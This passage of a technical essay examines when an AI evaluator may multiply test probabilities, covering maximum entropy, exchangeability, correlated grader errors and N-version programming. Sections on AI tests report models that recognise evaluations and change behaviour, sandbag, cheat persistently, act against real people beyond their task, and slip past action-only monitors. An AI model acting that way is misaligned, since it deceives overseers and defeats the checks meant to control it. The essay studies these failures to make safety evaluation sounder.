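According to Ferro and colleagues, Shore and Johnson's proof uses the strong version. The weak version alone allows a family of entropies, indexed by a number q, in which the usual entropy has q = 1. From the same marginals, q = 1/2 gives a joint probability of about 0.036, q = 1 gives 0.02, and q = 2 gives 0, which means the capability and the gap never occur together. The evaluator gets the product only because the strong version requires it, so the derivation assumes the independence she needed it to justify.

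The proof had other difficulties. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, concede that their original axioms do not imply the principle in the discrete case, which includes the running example. They repair the proof by adding an axiom that requires keeping the prior estimate when new information is consistent with it. *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* reviews the controversy and concludes that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rely on unreasonably strong assumptions.

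The simple objection behind the technical dispute is that not knowing of a link differs from knowing that there is none. Ferro and colleagues write that having no information about interaction "is not the same as having no correlations among systems". One evaluator might have studied hundreds of deployments and found gaps equally often with capable and weak models, while another has no data on the question. Maximum entropy gives both of them 0.02, but only the first has evidence for independence. The second is relying on a default, and a handful of observations could change her 0.02 a great deal.

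The best reply is that inquiry can't begin without some such rule. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, argues that every scientific model leaves out most of the universe, and that this is workable only if we can treat what we leave out as irrelevant. He therefore designs his method to preserve independence until someone explicitly introduces information about correlations. He says that nature does not impose this requirement and that we choose it because it is useful. An evaluator, for example, could never report a figure if she first had to investigate every conceivable connection between a model and its surroundings.

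As a policy for deciding what to leave out of a model, this seems right. But Caticha's condition is about two systems that the agent already believes to be independent, and it tells her to keep that belief when she receives news about one of them. It doesn't tell an agent with no view to adopt one. His method starts from a prior distribution and changes it as little as the new information requires. When the information consists only of new marginals, the change preserves the prior's cross-ratio:

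P(C and G) × P(neither) / (P(C only) × P(G only)).

If the evaluator starts with 0.25 in every cell, the ratio is 1, and learning the marginals 0.20 and 0.10 gives her the independent table, with a joint probability of 0.02. If experience with earlier models leads her to start instead with 0.418 for "C and G", 0.418 for "neither" and 0.082 for each of the other two, the ratio is about 26, and learning the same marginals gives her the dependent table, with a joint probability of 0.08. (This ratio is also why a weight of 1/26 made the colleague's preferences invariant.) The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference in joint probability comes entirely from the prior.

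An even spread doesn't always mean independence either, because the result depends on how she lists the possibilities. If she splits "C and G" into three ways harm could occur and leaves the other cells whole, she has six possibilities. Starting with equal probabilities for all six makes the ratio 3, and the marginals then lead to a joint probability of about 0.039. She would need a reason to prefer the four-cell list, and not knowing of any link between C and G isn't one.

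## Tests that are independent only given the model's true properties

An evaluator may have run her tests separately, so that nothing in one run could influence another. That justifies some multiplications, but not multiplying her own probabilities, because she tested the same model each time and can learn something from each result about the others.

### Chances, likelihoods and degrees of belief

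Suppose a safeguard is known to fail on 1% of attempts. If separate attempts don't affect each other, the chance that it fails on both of the next two is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Because the failure rate is known, this multiplication requires only conditional independence, which means that, given the rate, the result of one attempt carries no information about the next.

Usually nobody knows the failure rate, so the evaluator runs the attempts to learn about it and calculates how probable her results would be under each hypothesis. A run of 98 attempts without a failure has probability 0.99⁹⁸, or about 0.37, if the rate is 0.01, and 0.95⁹⁸, or about 0.0066, if the rate is 0.05. This result favours the lower rate by about 57 to 1. Multiplying the 98 likelihoods, one for each attempt, again requires the attempts to be independent only given the rate.

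However, results are independent given a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is specific enough. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a system that engineers test and also check by formal proof. In its model, the two results are independent given a correct specification and a failure rate of exactly 0.001, but not given a correct specification and a rate somewhere above 0.001. The second hypothesis is broad, like "the AI model is dangerous". For example, suppose a rate above 0.001 must be either 0.002 or 0.02, with equal probability. A test of 100 runs comes out clean with probability 0.82 at the lower rate and 0.13 at the higher one, or 0.48 on average. Two such tests both come out clean with probability 0.34, while squaring the average gives 0.23.

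An evaluator who doesn't know the failure rate may assign a probability of 0.01 to a failure on the next attempt, which is her average over all the rates she considers possible. If she squares that figure to get the probability of two failures, she treats the average as if it were the known rate. Squaring is correct only if the two failures are independent under her own probabilities, without conditioning on the true rate.

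### An unknown failure rate

Suppose she begins with a uniform prior, which spreads her belief evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, and then sees 98 clean runs. Bayes's rule gives each rate θ a density of 99(1 − θ)⁹⁸. The probability of failure on the next run is the average of θ, which is 1/100, or 0.01. The probability of failure on both of the next two runs is the average of θ², which is

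2 / (100 × 101) = 0.000198.

This is almost twice the product, 0.0001. A failure on the next run would be evidence that the rate is higher than she thought, and would raise her probability of another failure from 0.01 to 2/101, or about 0.0198. The error grows with the number of failures, and for four in a row the correct figure is about 23 times the product.

The same calculation works for any two events that are independent given the model's true properties. Let X be the chance of one event given those properties, and Y the chance of the other. The evaluator doesn't know X or Y, so her probability that both events occur is the expected value of X times Y:

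E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). It is positive when the properties that make one event more likely tend to make the other more likely too. For two runs at the same unknown rate, X and Y are the same quantity, so the covariance is the variance of the rate. In the example this is 0.000098, which is exactly how much the joint probability exceeds the product. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if she is certain of the rate.

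More clean runs don't reduce the product's relative error. After 9,998 of them, the probability of a failure on the next run is 0.0001, and the probability that the next two runs both fail is still almost twice the square of that. Seeing failures does reduce the error, because it lowers her relative uncertainty about the failure rate. If 99 of the 9,998 runs had failed, she would again give the next failure a probability of 0.01, but the product would be only about 1% too low.

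Whether the product is too optimistic also depends on how many failures the system can survive. After the 98 clean runs, the probability that at least one of the next 99 runs fails is 0.50, whereas treating them as independent gives 0.63. Uncertainty about the failure rate makes both long clean records and repeated failures more likely than independence implies. The product rule therefore overestimates the risk when a single failure matters, but underestimates it when the system can survive one failure but not two.

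The earlier case of a rushed release has this form. Suppose the evaluator assigns probability 0.25 to a rushed release and treats C and G as independent given whether it was rushed. If it was rushed, C has probability 0.50 and G has 0.34. If it wasn't, they have 0.10 and 0.02. The marginals are still 0.20 and 0.10, but the joint probability is 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.002 = 0.044. In the release decision, the expected utility of release falls from 6 to 1.2. The covariance can also be negative. If the developer took more care over the models most likely to be dangerous, so that G had probability 0.01 when C had 0.50, and 0.13 when C had 0.10, the joint probability would be 0.011.

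### What coherence requires

An evaluator who learns from failures but still multiplies the tests' separate probabilities has inconsistent probabilities. Gillies's *The subjective theory* (2000) sets out the argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. They measured a person's probability for an event by the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. If her prices violate the rule P(E and F) = P(E given F) × P(F), an opponent can choose a set of bets on which she loses whatever happens.

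Suppose she prices "both of the next two runs fail" at 0.0001, but would price a second failure at 0.0198 given a first. The opponent makes three trades with her:

- He pays her 100 for a ticket that pays 1,000,000 if both runs fail.
- He charges her 19,802 for a ticket that pays 1,000,000 if the second run fails, and refunds the price if the first run succeeds.
- He charges her 198 for a ticket that pays 19,802 if the first run fails.

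If the first run succeeds, she has received 100 and spent 198. If it fails, she spends the 19,802 she wins on the conditional ticket, and if the second run fails as well, the two payments of 1,000,000 cancel. She loses 98 in every case. She could avoid the loss by pricing the joint failure at 0.000198 or by keeping her estimate for the second run unchanged after the first fails, and coherence alone doesn't determine which she should do.

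### De Finetti's alternative to independence

De Finetti objected to treating repeated trials as independent when their underlying rate is unknown. An evaluator with a uniform prior over a model's failure rate gives each run a 0.50 chance of failing before any testing. If she also treated the runs as independent, she would give 98 clean runs a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰, and after seeing them she would still give the next run a 0.50 chance of failing. If she instead treats the runs as independent only given the unknown rate, she gives 98 clean runs a probability of 1/99, and after seeing them she gives the next run a 0.01 chance of failing.

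De Finetti replaced independence with exchangeability. A person regards a series of trials as exchangeable if her probability for any pattern of results depends only on the number of failures, not their order. In the example, a failure followed by a success has the same probability, 0.0098, as a success followed by a failure. De Finetti proved that if she regards the trials as exchangeable and the series could continue indefinitely, her probabilities are the same as if she considered the trials independent given an unknown failure rate and had a probability distribution over that rate. Independence is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on a single rate.

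The theorem also lets someone use the phrase "true failure rate" without believing that one exists. According to Gillies, Ramsey accepted at least two concepts of probability, one of them objective, while de Finetti tried to explain even apparently objective chances in terms of degrees of belief. For de Finetti, the unknown rate is a convenient way to describe how a person would learn from results, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the rate is objective.

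Exchangeability also fails if attackers learn from earlier attempts or the developer patches the safeguard halfway through. Three failures at the end of the series then mean something different from three at the beginning.

Mongin replied to de Finetti that a person may reasonably expect to learn nothing from one trial about the next. This is correct in some cases, such as when the rate is known to be 1%. But people test a new model because they don't know its rate, so the reply doesn't justify multiplying their results. It is a stronger argument for C and G, which concern different questions, though a rushed release could still link them.

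### A flaw that two tests share

Suppose two tests look for the same hazard in a model that has it. With probability 0.10 they share a flaw, and then each misses the hazard 90% of the time. Otherwise each misses it 5% of the time. The results are independent once we know whether the flaw is present. Each test misses with probability

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135,

and both miss with probability

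0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.083.

The product of the two marginals is 0.018. The joint probability exceeds this by the covariance, 0.065, which equals the variance of the miss rate. The earlier case of two firms whose test tasks may have leaked has the same form, except that the shared error here is missing a hazard rather than falsely reporting one.

The error matters most when both tests are negative. Suppose the hazard is C, with a prior probability of 0.20, and neither test gives false positives.

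| Tests that all find nothing | Probability that they would all miss C | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.135 | 0.033 |
| Two tests with the possible shared flaw | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| Two tests, if their misses were independent | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Ten tests with the possible shared flaw | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| One such test and a weak test without the flaw, which misses half the time | 0.068 | 0.017 |

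The evaluator who assumes independence believes that the second test has cut her remaining doubt to about a seventh of what it was, when more than half of it remains. She is wrong to multiply the likelihoods, because the two misses are independent given C and the state of the flaw, but not given C alone. More tests of the same kind reduce her doubt slowly, because the flaw makes most of them miss together. A much weaker test without the flaw is a better second test than a copy of the first.

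### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions in parallel and uses the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, a few ordinary programs would make an extremely reliable system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs easier to write.

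Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. They treated programs as random draws from all those that a population of programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ. Because the programmers work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, so the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ². This exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ across inputs. Failures on a random input are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs with probability zero. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

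Independence can be a poor approximation even when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as the product of their failure probabilities implies. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but their model requires seventeen. In another example, some inputs cause 60% of programs to fail. Adding versions then makes the system worse, because a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority on those inputs.

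We can read the shared-flaw example the same way, with tests in place of programs and hazardous models in place of inputs. If a hazard is harder to detect in some models than in others, separately designed tests will tend to miss it in the same models.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million further cases and compared their output with that of a program they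 had reason to trust.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 cases with shared failures, a difference of about 100 standard deviations.

Versions from different universities often failed together, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the result. Some of the faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle at one of them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and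 the first failed every time the second did. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application, and said that more versions might still achieve the required reliability if engineers allowed for joint failures. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the critics made inaccurate statements about it. The experiment is strong evidence that separate work doesn't guarantee independence, but its factor of ten can't be used to predict how dependent other programs, or tests of AI models, will be.

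One remedy is to make the versions differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams develop by different methods, and shows that this reduces the probability of simultaneous failure. In the covariance formula, two versions from one method share a single θ, so the extra term is a variance and cannot be negative. With two methods, the extra term is a covariance, which will be small or even negative if one method's hard inputs are easy for the other.

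### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

Combining different kinds of evidence looks like the same remedy applied to arguments. Evaluators do something close to this when they combine capability tests with tests of a deployment setting. Littlewood and Wright examined the approach for the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One "leg" of the argument is 4,602 test runs without an observed failure, and the other is a successful proof that the system meets its specification. The test leg is misleading if the oracle, which judges whether each output is right, is faulty, and the proof is misleading if the specification is wrong. A wrong specification could easily lead to a faulty oracle, so these two doubts may be correlated.

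In one of their examples, the specification and the oracle each have a 0.80 probability of being correct. The probability that both are correct is 0.70, but it would be 0.64 if the two were independent. The doubt about the claim is 0.12 with the proof alone, 0.074 with the tests alone, and 0.062 with both, so the proof adds little to the tests.

In a more favourable example, the doubt is 0.12 after either leg alone and 0.045 after both. Multiplying the two doubts would give about 0.014, but this would be wrong even if the legs were perfectly separate, because both doubts include the same prior doubt about the claim (about 0.20 on the example's figures) and multiplying them counts it twice. If the results were independent given whether the claim is true, multiplying likelihoods would lower the doubt to about 0.07. The actual figure is lower because the specification and the oracle are both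 wrong with probability 0.10 in this example, compared with 0.175 under independence. Since the errors that could mislead both legs tend not to occur together, multiplying likelihoods gives a conservative estimate.

Adding a good result can lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright found a set of beliefs under which clean tests alone raise confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.9996, and the proof alone raises it to 0.966. But adding the proof to the clean tests lowers confidence from 0.9996 to 0.967. They cautiously assume that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, so a pass makes a wrong specification more likely. Here, the probability of a wrong specification rises from about 0.0004 to 0.037. They doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs, but a rule that simply multiplies doubts could not produce this effect.

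### Long clean records, and when independence is cautious

Sometimes runs aren't independent even at a fixed failure rate. One bad input may leave software in a corrupted state, or a self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row on one stretch of road. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with two unknown quantities: the overall chance that a run fails, and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. Runs are independent when the two are equal. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as how confident she is that the failure rate is very low and how much she doubts that runs are independent. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the system consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

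If she is sure the runs are independent, each clean run increases this minimum confidence. If she thinks positive dependence is possible and can't assume the software is free of faults, clean runs eventually reduce it. Suppose she hopes the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and needs it to be below 1 in 10,000. At the rate she hopes for, the probability that a million independent runs all succeed is only about 0.00005. If the rate were just above her limit but the runs were perfectly correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail together, that probability would be 0.9999. A very long clean record therefore supports the second explanation over the first. In practice, the runs could be correlated because the test inputs were all easy or because the oracle was missing failures.

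A small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one case with 100,000 runs and no failures, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.000047. If she gives positive dependence a probability of 0.0035, she can be 99% confident only that the rate is below 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times as high. These are worst-case figures, so they show how much the conclusion can depend on the assumption, not how unreliable the system probably is.

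The effect is much smaller if the software, such as a simple shutdown system, might be free of faults. Confidence then levels off instead of falling. A few observed failures also help, because they show that the runs can't be perfectly correlated. With enough later successes, confidence can approach certainty despite the initial doubts.

Salako and Zhao find that early in testing, a strong belief in independence can be more conservative than doubting it. As runs without a failure accumulate, that belief becomes the more optimistic position. Doubts about negative dependence, where a failure makes the next run less likely to fail, hardly change the result when no run has failed. The independence assumption therefore needs the most support when an evaluator relies on a very long record with no failures, and when she can't rule out positive dependence.

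## Evidence on whether tests of AI systems are independent

Before multiplying two test results, the evaluator can apply the invariance condition by asking whether learning the capability result would change any of her bets on the deployment tests.

She could ask the same question about bets on the gap itself, and the answer can differ. An unreliable grader that marks both tests links their results even if C and G are unrelated. Skill at breaking software can also link C to G, even if unrelated teams run the tests. Both kinds of link matter because she needs the probability of C and G given all her results.

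Researchers have mostly studied these links one at a time, and usually for other purposes. Their evidence shows that a link exists more clearly than it shows how far the joint probability is from the product of the individual probabilities.

### One model and the same testers

Both tests examine the same model, and often the same people run them with the same tools and deadline. Testers may not find the prompts, tools or number of attempts needed to bring out everything the model can do, a failure called under-elicitation. This makes the capability score too low, and it may also make the deployment result look too good, because the safeguards faced a weaker opponent in testing than they will in use. An evaluator who learns that outsiders got far more out of the model should therefore raise the probabilities of both C and G.

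The two figures are linked because she doesn't know how large the shortfall is. If she knew that her team always drew out four-fifths of a model's ability, she could correct both figures and then multiply them.

A test can underestimate an AI agent's abilities if it allows too few attempts. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public comparison of AI agents, reports that every model solves substantially more tasks at least once in several attempts than it solves every time. An agent with a 0.30 chance of solving a task on each of ten independent attempts will solve it at least once with probability 0.97, so a test that allows only one attempt will probably miss an ability that an attacker would find by trying repeatedly.

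A model might also hold back on purpose. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) reports that researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some models can do this when told to, but had no evidence of models doing it unprompted. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026), published later that year, cites newer results in which models did worse on evaluations that seemed to be about safety than on ones that seemed to be about capability. The essay is weak evidence because it proposes a countermeasure and doesn't measure the effect. If the effect is real, it would distort any two tests that both look like safety tests.

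Sometimes a single run supplies evidence for both C and G. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems, although it did no damage. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. The testers learned from each incident about both what the model could do and how well the setting contained it. An evaluator who uses such a run to estimate both probabilities can't treat the estimates as based on separate evidence.

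### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, clean results from both tests may reflect that recognition rather than the absence of hazards. Suppose the capability tests find nothing, but the evaluator later learns that C is true. She now has some reason to think the model can tell tests from real use, and so to trust the clean deployment result less.

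Signs of awareness have become much more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. More recent figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about which way those choices changed,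 or by how much.

Other developers' models show the same trend. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the research lab Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of testing rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months. Since this awareness has grown along with general ability, a strong capability result is a reason to doubt a clean deployment result.

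Awareness of being tested matters here only if it changes what models do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic looked for a causal effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

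*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the whole experiment, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

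OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with all six models it studied doing worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined the decisions agents make when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation, or an incorrect one, shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the wrong objective.

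So awareness can bias a test result upward or downward, depending on the model and on what it infers the test is measuring. The evaluator could correct each result separately if she knew the size of the bias, but here she may not even know its sign. The link between her two results could also be negative. If the capability test has an obvious purpose and the deployment test a disguised one, a model may infer the first purpose correctly and the second incorrectly, which may bias the two results in opposite directions.

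Measuring the bias requires data from real use. According to *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, even indirect signs of awareness, such as readings of a model's internal states, need checking against deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a partial remedy, in which OpenAI takes anonymised conversations from a recent deployment and has a new model reply to them before its release. Outsiders don't have such conversations, so OpenAI also tried a public collection called WildChat. It had five of its models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its estimates for real use. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and one of the five models tested.

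### Shared graders and leaked answers

An evaluator can save a great deal of work by using AI models to grade both of her tests. Choosing graders from different companies helps keep the results independent only if those companies' models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different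 companies, which may make better models less useful for checking each other.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two good models may both answer correctly and be marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, with human ratings as the standard.

In one experiment, the most accurate model from each company graded the other models. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

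*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' individual error rates were between 28% and 36%. Multiplying these nine rates, which assumes that the errors are independent, gives a chance of about 1 in 25,000 that all nine models are wrong on the same item. They were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, about 1 in 20.

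Kohli converts the correlation between the judges into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were right on 91% of items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on nearly all the items they agreed on.

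Hard items would make even unrelated judges err together. Kohli therefore simulated independent judges who faced items of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy when items were grouped into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels. Judging sentences differs from grading a transcript for danger, but the panel did no better on a somewhat closer task, choosing the better of two responses, where it was worth 2.0 votes.

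Errors in forecasts are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Many of the models in these studies are well behind today's best, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect that newer models err more independently.

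A shared grader can make C and G dependent for an evaluator who initially treated them as independent. Suppose that before testing she gives C a probability of 0.40 and G a probability of 0.20. One grader marks both tests, and she gives a probability of 0.324 that it misses every hazard and 0.676 that it misses none. Both tests come back clean. Her probabilities fall to 0.20 for C and 0.10 for G, as in the running example, while her probability that the grader misses everything rises to 0.50. Either hazard can now be present only if the grader misses everything, so her joint probability is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.04, twice the product of her separate probabilities for C and G. This higher joint probability lowers the expected utility of release from 6 to 2.

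The same blind spot may also exist in deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one frontier model to monitor another is now typical. If the monitor makes the same mistakes as the grader of the capability test, an error in that test and a real gap in the safeguards have the same cause.

One leak of test material could raise the evaluator's figure for C and lower her figure for G. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that some answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find information on the web, have leaked through papers, blog posts and code repositories. A model can come across them as it searches. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Leaked answers make a model look more capable. If scenarios from a deployment test leak together with the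 expected behaviour, the model will look safer too.

### A capability that weakens the safeguards

The links described so far come mostly from the tests. The most direct link arises when the capability itself causes the gap, as in the earlier case of a model that can attack its own containment software. The best recent evidence comes from AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They are also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when instructed to.

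In simulated containment tests, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account by 凤凰网科技, reports that the success rate of Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest setting was more than three times that of earlier models. This rate counts only the runs in which the model made an attempt, and the model refused in almost two-thirds of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. The results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, but they are evidence of ability, which is relevant because G is a claim about what a model could do in its setting.

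We can work out how strong such a link has to be before it changes the evaluator's advice. Let a gap be r times as likely if the model has the capability as if it doesn't, and keep the marginals at 0.20 and 0.10. Then

P(C and G) = 0.02r / (0.20r + 0.80).

This is 0.02 when r is 1 and about 0.043 when r is 3. It reaches 0.05, where release breaks even, when r is 4. In the dependent table, r is 16. She can't get the value of r from AISI's comparison, since it concerns different models in a simulated setting and not one model in a particular deployment. But the comparison makes a ratio of three or four seem quite possible for a model whose dangerous capability is in software.

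### Weak points that safeguards share

A deployment setting usually has several safeguards, and the probability that something gets past all of them depends on whether they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, October 2025) examines this for seven techniques for making models safe. It checks each technique against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

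Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings, and a variant (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that these share almost all their failure modes, and five are common to all three:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
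- Models develop a strong tendency to deceive early in training.
- Narrow training produces misbehaviour across many other areas.
- Checking a model's work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways.

Other combinations of techniques share fewer failure modes. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. By Dung and Mai's reasoning, the only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous generalisation, and they suggest that using the two together could prevent almost all other failures. They also find fewer shared weaknesses in two more radical techniques, but these cost more, and commercial developers would have less reason to adopt them.

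Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reason about techniques without measuring failure rates, and they don't cover safety evaluations, so their results can't show that two tests are dependent. Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode also isn't enough to work out how often they fail together. An evaluator could still use their list of failure modes to look for common causes. For example, early deception could defeat all three cheap techniques, and a deceptive model might also conceal its abilities in a capability test.

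### Multiplying the stages of a long task

Evaluators also multiply success rates within a single capability test. If a model completes a long task about once in a thousand runs, measuring that rate directly takes many thousands of runs. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided long tasks into milestones, estimated how often a model got from each one to the next, and multiplied the rates. Five stages with a success rate of 0.25 each give an overall rate of about one in a thousand, and estimating a rate of 0.25 takes far fewer runs.

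*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) compared this method's estimates with models' actual success on whole tasks. The method underestimated success on many realistic tasks, which the paper attributes to its restrictive assumptions. A second method, in which an expert guides the model by choosing among its proposed steps, underestimated success on every task, and more severely. Underestimating a dangerous capability is a worse error than overestimating it.

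Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can underestimate how often a model completes the whole task. A model may complete the task by a route that skips one of the milestones, and the product doesn't count those successes. Success at one stage may also mean that the model has found an approach that will work at the next. Suppose a model finds a good approach in half its runs. It passes each of four stages with probability 0.9 in those runs and 0.1 in the others. Testers who start every stage afresh will measure an average success rate of 50% per stage, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6%, but the model completes the whole task in about 33% of runs. The experts in the study of cyberattacks by Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the probability of success at each step given success at the one before.

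In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a simple model fits data on research and engineering tasks fairly well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so its success rate on two-hour tasks is the square of its rate on one-hour tasks, as if the two hours were independent. This is some evidence that multiplying success rates can work on average over many tasks, but the errors that Højmark and colleagues found could still affect any one task.

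### Where the dependence looks weaker

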